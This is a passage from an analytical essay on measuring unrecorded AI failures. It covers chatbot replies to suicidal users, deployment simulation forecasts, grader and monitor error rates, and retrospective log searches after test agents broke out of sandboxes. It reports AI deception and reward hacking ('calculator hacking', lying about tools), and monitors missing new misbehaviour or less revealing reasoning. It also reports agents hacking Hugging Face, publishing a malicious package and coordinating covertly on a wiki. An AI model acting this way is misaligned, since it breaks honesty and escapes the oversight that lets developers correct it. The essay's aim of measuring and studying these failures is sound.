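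The assumed shares are therefore very likely too high for ordinary conversations about suicide, and so is the total of 4 million. The size of the overestimate is much harder to determine. Anthropic has published three scores for Claude Opus 4.1, which show how strongly the answer depends on the test. The model replied appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 56% of longer test conversations. When it had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes mishandled, its score was 36%. The table applies the corresponding failure rates to the 12 million relevant conversations of 2025.

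| Where the share comes from | Undesired replies | Bad conversations out of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, continuing older models' conversations | 64% | 7.7 million |
| Claude Opus 4.1, longer test conversations | 44% | 5.3 million |
| Mengesha and colleagues, average for 2025 | 33% | 4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.1, single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 340,000 |
| Invented, for comparison | 1% | 120,000 |

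None of these shares describes ordinary use, and small differences in a test can change them a lot. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the lead author's company. Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but to 10% once the researchers added the words "This is for a presentation". OpenAI's own score for the August version of GPT-5 on requests for self-harm instructions also changed, from 80.5% in the October document to 85.8% in the November one.

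*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. This is far below Mengesha and colleagues' 60%, although one would expect the worst replies in this group. But the 9.9% doesn't refute their figure or set an upper limit on it, because it leaves out replies that merely failed to discourage self-harm, which they count as bad.

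Mengesha and colleagues cared more about the trend than the level, because a stable bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. They concluded that bad conversations had grown 1.7-fold while relevant ones had grown threefold, so chatbots were getting safer per conversation. OpenAI's figures partly support this. The company estimated that undesired replies about self-harm had fallen by 65% in live use since the August version, close to the 60% fall that the assumed shares imply.

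The drop from the older GPT-4o has weaker support. Clinicians who compared it with the October model on hard self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers in the newer model, but a drop from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%. If 8% is right for the October model, a 52% fall puts GPT-4o at about 17%. Bad conversations would then have grown about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, nearly as fast as relevant ones. The clinicians and the automated graders judged different conversations, so 17% is no more reliable than 60%. But the bias can differ between models, in which case it doesn't cancel out.

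A better figure would have to come from a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but this figure also comes from deliberately challenging cases, and the report gives no absolute rate.

### Who has a relevant conversation

The 0.15% figure has its own problems, which could make the estimate too low or too high. OpenAI counted users whose conversations had explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many people who seek support over self-harm show no such signs, so on this point the estimate is too low. It is also too low if people have more than one relevant conversation a week, and too high if one long conversation is counted again each week. The rate is also from autumn 2025 and may have been different in January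 2024.

An estimate of the total can depend heavily on how cases are defined. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, had at least some mental-health content.

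False alarms also make it hard to estimate anything so rare. Suppose 0.15% of users qualify, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It will flag about 0.235% of all users, and more than two-fifths of those flags will be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it published no error rates for its detector.

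Extending OpenAI's figures to other companies, which had up to 40% of the users, has a limited effect on the total. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini by May 2026, and Character.AI could well have a higher rate, since its chatbots are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with them. But if 40% of users were on other platforms, a rate three times as high there would raise the total by 80%, and a rate a third as high would lower it by 27%. The reply share is a larger source of error because it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction, from 2 million to 8 million for 2025, which seems too narrow.

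### Twelve entries and four million conversations

For the same question, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Dividing 12 by 4 million gives 0.0003%, but this is not the share recorded, because the database counts entries, not conversations.

The six individual cases among the 12 involve people who died, harmed themselves or considered harming themselves. Cases like these in the news often involve thousands of messages, so one entry may cover many bad conversations. Three entries report safety tests, which put no user at risk. The remaining three are general: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, and a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

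Mengesha and colleagues also had a language model estimate how many harms the 12 entries described. It estimated between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from the last two general entries. Dividing the higher number by 4 million gives 2.8%, about 9,000 times the first result. Using that number also makes the comparison partly circular, because OpenAI's figures on suicidal users both appear in the record and help produce the total. Those figures count users in distress, whether or not the chatbot replied badly.

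If we instead count people who came to physical harm, the record has at most six for 2025. The total would be the number of bad conversations multiplied by the chance that one of them contributes to an injury. If that chance is one in 10,000, 4 million bad conversations would mean 400 injured people, and the record would hold at most 1.5% of them. If it is one in 100,000, there would be 40 injured people, and the record would hold at most 15%. Nobody has measured this chance, so the recorded share of injuries is unknown even if the estimate of 4 million is right.

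The conclusion is firmer for conversations. The table's lowest total is 120,000, less than a thirtieth of the 4 million estimate. Even if that total were right and each of the six people had 100 separate bad conversations, the record would cover only 0.5% of all bad conversations.

### Asking people whether something happened to them

A population survey can estimate the total without company data. Researchers ask a random sample of people whether a particular harm happened to them in the past year, then apply the proportion who say yes to the whole population. Victims who never complained are as likely to be sampled as those who did.

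But people forget, misjudge dates, and often can't tell that AI was involved. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 adults whether they lost money in the past year to a scam that used a deepfake, a realistic fake video or voice made with AI. Fifty of them did, but 10 have forgotten or would rather not say, and 20 never realised that a deepfake was used, so only 20 answer yes. If just 1% of the other 9,950 also answer yes, because they misdate an older scam or blame AI for an ordinary one, the survey total would be about 120. That is more than double the true number, even though it includes only 20 of the 50 real victims.

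Surveys measure common harms better than rare ones, because a few mistaken answers make less difference when the total is large. Researchers can also ask what people observed, such as whether a video of a celebrity had recommended the investment, and then judge for themselves whether AI was involved. This won't help when a hidden model rejects a loan application, because the applicant saw nothing that could show whether AI was involved.

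Among AI-related harms, fraud is the easiest one for comparing surveys with complaints. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. Victims mentioned AI in only about 4,400 of them, but about 62,000 concerned a kind of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The number of AI-related complaints could therefore be 14 times as high as the number in which victims mentioned AI.

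Complaints, in turn, cover only a small share of victims. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the Federal Trade Commission, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives 88,000 victims in 2025 if we count only complaints that mention AI, and 1.24 million if we count all the cryptocurrency cases.

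The multiplier may not suit this kind of fraud. The FBI's centre is only one of the places where victims can complain, so its share should be below 4.8% and the total higher. But the average loss in the cryptocurrency complaints is about $117,000. People who lose that much are presumably more willing to complain than someone who paid for a worthless diet pill, which would make the total lower. The surveys also predate the spread of generative AI.

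For the same year, the AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries on deepfake investment scams, and a language model estimated that they covered between 23 and 970,166 harms. With 1.24 million victims, the recorded share would be between 0.002% and 78%. Before an analyst can use a survey to measure what such entries miss, someone has to read them and count the people they describe.

### Drug reactions and road crashes

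Medicine and road safety have better independent totals, and researchers in both fields have compared them with official reports for decades. In many countries, health workers can report suspected adverse drug reactions to a national body. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed studies that compared these voluntary reports with the reactions found by monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, they put under-reporting as high as 94%, which leaves about 6% recorded.

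Researchers who make this comparison have to convert both counts to comparable rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions in an actively monitored group per 10,000 daily doses used. An AI developer could similarly compare user complaints with failures found in a monitored sample, each per 10,000 conversations.

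Researchers match police records of road injuries with hospital or other medical records, person by person, to see who is missing. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) collects results from several countries, and the table shows some of them alongside the figures for drugs.

| Harm | Recorded share |
|---|---|
| Adverse drug reactions, Hazell and Shakir's review | About 6% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis (a life-threatening skin reaction), Canada | 4% |
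| Severe skin reactions to drugs, one Australian centre | 72% |
| Road-crash injuries, Queensland | About a third |
| Road casualties, France | 38% |
| Road injuries needing hospital care, Hong Kong | 58–60% |
| Non-fatal road injuries treated as outpatients, Hyderabad | 2.3% |

Even severe cases can go unreported. Canadian hospitals had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis over six years, but only about 27 reached the national monitoring programme. The Australian centre reported 18 times as large a share of reactions that were similarly hard to overlook. A single average reporting rate, whether for drugs or for roads, hides differences this large.

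Even within one country, a reporting rate doesn't convert directly into a national total. The French rate of 38%, from a study of 59,714 casualties, implies multiplying police counts by about 2.7, but a later study that corrected national counts using a medical registry arrived at 3.4. The country as a whole probably had a different mix of crashes from the linked records, and some casualties may have been missing from both sources.

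Health workers' own accounts suggest much better reporting than monitoring does. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 of them, and 62% said that they had always reported the suspected reactions they knew about. Of those who had never reported any, 78% said they would have done so if they had recognised one. The 62% doesn't conflict with the 6%, which is a share of reactions rather than of people. Health workers can be fairly conscientious about reporting what they notice and still report very little of what happens. Similarly, an AI developer that discloses every failure it finds could still disclose very few of the failures that occur.

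Rafe and Das's own study shows how a record can favour conspicuous cases even when officials write every entry. They searched all 5 million police crash reports in Texas from 2017 to 2025 for keywords that would indicate a pregnant person. An AI model then read the 6,840 reports that the search flagged, along with about 500,000 of the others to estimate what the search had missed. They used state birth figures to estimate how many pregnant drivers to expect, and the reports mentioned at most 3.1% of that number in any year. The strongest predictor of a mention was an injury to the driver, which multiplied the odds by about 22. Yet in one study they cite, the mother had no serious injury in 83% of the crashes that led to a fetal death.

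### When these rates would transfer to AI

Applying one of these figures to AI, for example by assuming that the record holds 6% of failures and scaling up, would work only if AI harms reached the record by a similar route. Doctors have a form to fill in and a national body to send it to, and police attend crashes as part of their job, whereas news-based AI databases depend on a journalist writing a story and often on a volunteer submitting it. Robotaxis are an exception because American companies are legally required to report certain crashes, so the share of robotaxi crashes that gets recorded may be higher than the share for ordinary road crashes.

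The people affected would also need to be about as likely to recognise the cause. Someone in hospital after a crash knows the crash happened, so road figures are a poor guide to failures that users can't see. Drug reactions are a closer match, since a rash or a dizzy spell has many possible causes. But a patient knows which drugs they took, while a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved.

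A recording rate also has to come from cases of similar severity. The Hong Kong figure covers people who needed hospital care and the Hyderabad figure covers outpatients, and the two differ by a factor of about 25. A rate for deaths and serious injuries is a poor guide to how often bad advice that wasted somebody's afternoon gets recorded. An average rate also doesn't carry over to a group with a different mix of cases. In Hong Kong the police recorded only about a third of the children and cyclists who needed hospital care, and AI failures that affect people with little public voice may be similarly under-recorded. Rates also go out of date. Seven times as many Americans used chatbots at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2024, so the number of failures can grow much faster than the number of journalists covering them.

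Most of these differences suggest that the recorded share is lower for AI than for medicine, at least for diffuse failures when each occasion is counted separately. This is a judgement by analogy, since nobody has measured AI's share directly. It supports using 6% as a rough ceiling for such failures, so 59 of them in the record would imply at least 980 in total. It does not support that ceiling for conspicuous failures, or for faults counted once however many people they affect, because their recorded share could be far higher.

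## Sampling ordinary use to find failures nobody reported

A developer that keeps its users' conversations can check the replies in a random sample of them, which is better than borrowing a rate from medicine. This can find failures that no user complained about, including some that no user noticed.

A random draw gives every conversation the same chance of selection. If all 1,000 failures in the earlier example had happened in logged conversations, a random tenth of the conversations would contain about 10 conspicuous failures and 90 diffuse ones. The correction rate among them would be close to the true 17%, rather than the 69% in the record.

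Reviewing the sample can reintroduce some of the skew. If reviewers recognise 90% of the conspicuous failures in the sample but only 30% of the diffuse ones, they would find nine conspicuous failures and 27 diffuse ones. The correction rate among those 36 would be about 28%, which is too high but much closer to the true rate than 69%.

Sampling also misses whatever a conversation doesn't show. Reviewers can't tell whether a user took a wrong dose given in a reply, and they will miss slow harms such as dependence if they read only single replies. Very rare failures may not appear in the sample.

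### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to take such a sample before a model has any users. The method, *deployment simulation*, replays real conversations between users and an older model, but has the new model write the last reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, sets out five steps.

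1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each known kind, and use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real traffic and compare.

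The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing facts. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the replies.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They didn't look at the real outcomes until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were also blind, although the model had been in use for weeks by then.

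The sample was random only within part of ChatGPT's traffic. It covered users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, API use and any conversation with an attached file. People may well keep their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, so the rates for those topics could be too low. The researchers sampled messages rather than people, so heavy users count for more.

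A sample from a single week could also easily be misleading. In the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's time in use than between successive models, although OpenAI was changing its system prompts during these periods.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so simulated conversations that resemble real use have an advantage over purpose-written tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

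### Forecasts and outcomes

In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's standard test, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven.

Part of that gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the standard test's six misses. Every model had a perfect score on extremism, so the test predicted no change. That is a real weakness in the test, but without extremism the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the standard test in seven. Where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight cases out of 14 and the standard test in nine.

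The table gives some of the rates that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
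| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. The forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, even though the rate tripled. But for GPT-5.4, all five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates. Those errors may share a cause, and one release is limited evidence, but anyone who relies on these forecasts should allow for more misbehaviour than they predict.

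The researchers had also expected the simulation to beat a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support their hypothesis (p = 0.66). The scoring penalised errors on common misbehaviour most heavily, and the simulation's poor forecast for invented facts accounted for more than the whole gap in average score. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot and in only three of the nine whose rates stayed fairly stable, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

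This result matters more for forecasting unreported failures than for counting them, because the simpler forecast also comes from a random sample, drawn from the older model's real traffic. Once a model is in use, its developer can sample its real traffic instead of simulating it.

The real rates also bear on the claim that the record favours conspicuous failures, which has so far had little measurement behind it. The four most common misbehaviours in the table are all deceptions that a user could easily overlook. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 87 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, the subject of some of the best-known chatbot cases. Unsafe help with self-harm is far more serious than an invented fact. Someone would still have to count the matching entries in the incident databases to complete the comparison, but it would be surprising if they held 87 reports of an invented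 fact for each report about self-harm.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do a calculation and behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking* and classes it as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that is rewarded in training but isn't what the developer wanted. The failure was inconspicuous because the calculation may well have been correct, which gave users little reason to complain and journalists nothing to report.

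Calculator hacking was nevertheless common. OpenAI says that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in its comparison of these models, which puts it above the 0.32% of replies in which GPT-5.4 invented facts. The upper limit is less certain. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports some form of deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's traffic, against 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but those figures come from a different monitor and include reward hacking without giving a separate figure for it. The rate for calculator hacking was probably between one reply in 300 and one in 13.

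OpenAI described the behaviour publicly in December 2025. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before the release. But they ran that audit afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour, and they consider the result limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT's traffic over these releases, which is reassuring only to the extent that their audits could have recognised it.

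Whether the failure counts as fixed depends on when it is checked. Under GPT-5.2 the rate was 11 per 100,000 replies, a fall of at least 29-fold. Someone grading corrections in January 2026 could reasonably have recorded a large improvement, confirmed by measurements in real use. Two months later, under GPT-5.4, the rate was 35 per 100,000, still far below the original level but three times the GPT-5.2 rate, so some of the improvement was lost. In a service that sends 100 million replies a day (an invented figure), that rate would produce about 35,000 cases daily.

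The simulation missed this rebound, predicting a further fall from GPT-5.2's rate. Its forecast of 1.7 was about 21 times too low, the largest error for any GPT-5.4 category. When the model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the forecasts that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any remaining gap between simulated and real rates could not come from a change in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained, including this one, so they came mainly from the simulated environment. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users, and say they have since dealt with this. Without such differences, the largest error would have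 been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools remain difficult to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. For coding agents, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools. When that model had no extra information, a judge comparing a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. When researchers gave the model aids such as the original session and a copy of the code, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

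### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly chosen replies and finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 100,000 replies, the limit is 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure. At that rate, a service that sends a billion replies a month could still produce 30,000 failures in that time.

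OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain no cases 37% of the time. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Some of the most dangerous failures could be that rare, and OpenAI still uses adversarial tests to look for them.

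Estimating a failure rate takes more data than detecting that it isn't zero. Ten failures in 200,000 replies give an estimate of 5 per 100,000, with a 95% range of about 2.4 to 9.2. Narrowing the range to roughly 20% either way takes about 100 failures, which at that rate requires about 2 million replies.

A new kind of failure may also have to appear several times before an auditor sees a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times. A kind with a true rate of 0.0029% would occur about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times only once in 200 such samples. The audit found no new kind, so they concluded that none had a rate above 0.0029%. That conclusion depends on their assumption, and an auditor could easily miss ten cases of something nobody has thought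 of.

One way to estimate rare failures is to sample more heavily where they are likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations are about medicines. A reviewer checks 50,000 of those and finds 50 dangerous replies, a rate of 0.1%. These failures therefore occur in about 1 per 100,000 of all conversations, and the estimate is fairly precise. A uniform sample of 100,000 would have contained about one such reply. But if the reviewer also checks 50,000 of the other conversations and finds no failures, those conversations could still contribute up to about 6 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. Targeted sampling is therefore much less precise for failures that nobody expected.

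### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read a million conversations, so a model usually does the judging. It will miss some failures and raise some false alarms. Its recall is the fraction of failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the fraction of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. Given both, an analyst can work back from the share it flags to the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

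Suppose a judge with 80% recall and 99.9% specificity flags 0.3% of replies. The true failure rate is (0.003 − 0.001) / 0.799, or 0.25%. In 100,000 replies, the judge would flag 200 of the 250 failures and about 100 acceptable replies. If the same judge flags only 0.1% of replies, the formula gives zero, because false alarms alone could explain every flag.

A small error in the specificity greatly changes the estimated failure rate. The first judge's flag rate of 0.3% implies a true rate of 0.13% if the specificity is 99.8%, but 0.31% if it is 99.95%. Estimating specificity this precisely requires checking many replies. Even if a reviewer examines 1,000 acceptable replies and finds no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which is enough to account for all the flags.

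Having people check the judge's output directly usually takes less work. Suppose they read all 300 flagged replies and confirm 200 as failures. They then read 3,000 of the other 99,700, chosen at random, and find no failures. By the formula for a clean sample, the judge could have missed failures in up to 0.1% of the 99,700, or about 100 replies. If the readers' judgments are correct, the total number of failures is between 200 and 300.

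The published rates are low enough for grader errors to matter. The grader flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, and wrongly flagging one acceptable reply in 27,000 could produce that rate. OpenAI had validated its graders, but Williams and colleagues say the rates come from a measurement that may be imperfect. Accurate forecasts don't show that the grader is accurate, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses half of all invented facts, both numbers will be halved and the forecast will look just as accurate.

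OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms for invented facts, the most common misbehaviour in the table. In another test, GPT-5.5's score on hate dropped because of requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

The same card reports recall for a different monitor, which watches coding agents inside the company. The monitor's recall was 97.6% on 21 real sessions that staff had labelled as serious misbehaviour, and 69% on 63 borderline sessions. Twenty-one sessions are too few to establish a recall above 90%, and they may be easier than average to detect because somebody had already found them.

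To imitate unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed each category in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least 2 on its severity scale of 0 to 4, but gave fewer than half a 3. Human reviewers mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4, so most of the serious failures of a new kind could have gone unread. OpenAI said it was developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

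A monitor's recall can also change from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. If a monitor's recall fell from, say, 90% to 45%, flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better aligned, so much of the fall in flags may reflect better behaviour. But an analyst needs the monitor's recall for each model to compare their rates of misbehaviour.

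### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five of the company's models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in the rewritten replies with those in real traffic.

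For 95% of the predictions, the error was less than a factor of about 11. In a similar comparison of three models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations were with much older models and could not have contained this behavior.

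Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some kinds of deception are hard to recognise without it. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for hidden uncertainty.

WildChat is a much weaker guide to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agentic work as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour, because those six categories make up most of that group. A few very large errors may dominate one average and not the other. Either way, WildChat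 is a poor basis for an outsider's estimate of how often coding agents go wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that this judge may favour OpenAI's own models. Such a ranking may show which model misbehaves more, but only the developers have the traffic needed to check the rates. Until they do, it is unclear whether the estimates for other companies' models are also off by a factor of two or three.

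### Journalists grading news answers

An auditor can avoid both private data and AI judges by asking the questions and having experts read every answer. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news. The study covered 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

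The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the average rate for the other three was about 35%.

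Few of these faults would become incidents. A reader who gets a wrong attribution probably won't notice it, let alone report it to a database, but the study still counted it. The 45% doesn't apply to everything people ask chatbots, though. According to DW, the broadcasters asked the assistants common news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" The study didn't randomly sample users' real questions, even those about news.

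OpenAI's own measurements look far better. Its December 2025 system card says that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web browsing, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, including current events and news. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT use, and a model graded the answers. GPT-5.2 was also newer than the assistants in the EBU study, and the two studies defined errors differently. The unit of measurement may matter just as much. If the 1% refers to individual claims, an answer with 20 independent claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim.

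Repeating an audit with the same method can show whether failures are becoming less common overall, which a list of announced fixes can't. The EBU and BBC compared the BBC's part of the new study with a smaller one the BBC had published in February 2025. The share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round appears to have come out by early December 2026.

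## Searching old logs and planting known failures

Even a large random sample of conversations is unlikely to include a failure as rare as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. A developer that learns of one such case can search its old logs for similar ones. This *look-back search* can find failures that nobody had noticed, but most will resemble the case that prompted it. To estimate how many failures a search misses, a developer can plant known failures in the logs and count how many the search finds.

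### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Several retrospective searches followed the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off, when agents running on these models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were trying to solve their test problems, partly by looking for the answers.

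According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the break-in with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. It made the break-in public on 16 July, when OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and a day later investigators connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

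Some OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to one of the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July, then blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Someone grading corrections that day could fairly have marked the fault as "changed", but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

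The breach was conspicuous, and it had a named victim that could detect it. Its entry in the AI Incident Database has 12 reports.

### What the searches found

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

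The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The library's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, apparently without anyone tracing it to Claude. Part of this failure was therefore corrected quickly, but the failure still stayed out of the record.

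The July search missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent review. The runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

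OpenAI also searched back through millions of training and test runs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports rare cases during training in which agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to collaborate. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the weeks after the breach Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

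In one retrospective search, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents without needing inside access. The posts were on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to Willison's timeline, the posts began on 24 May, and a moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped, presumably because OpenAI had intervened. The public learned of the episode only in September.

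| Search | Material searched | What it found | Delay | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents | April to 24 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, August | Runs left out in July | One incident | January to August | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, wider search | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents | None new | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, after the breach | Millions of training and test runs | Rare unauthorised collaboration between agents | First signs in May, investigated from 19 July | OpenAI |
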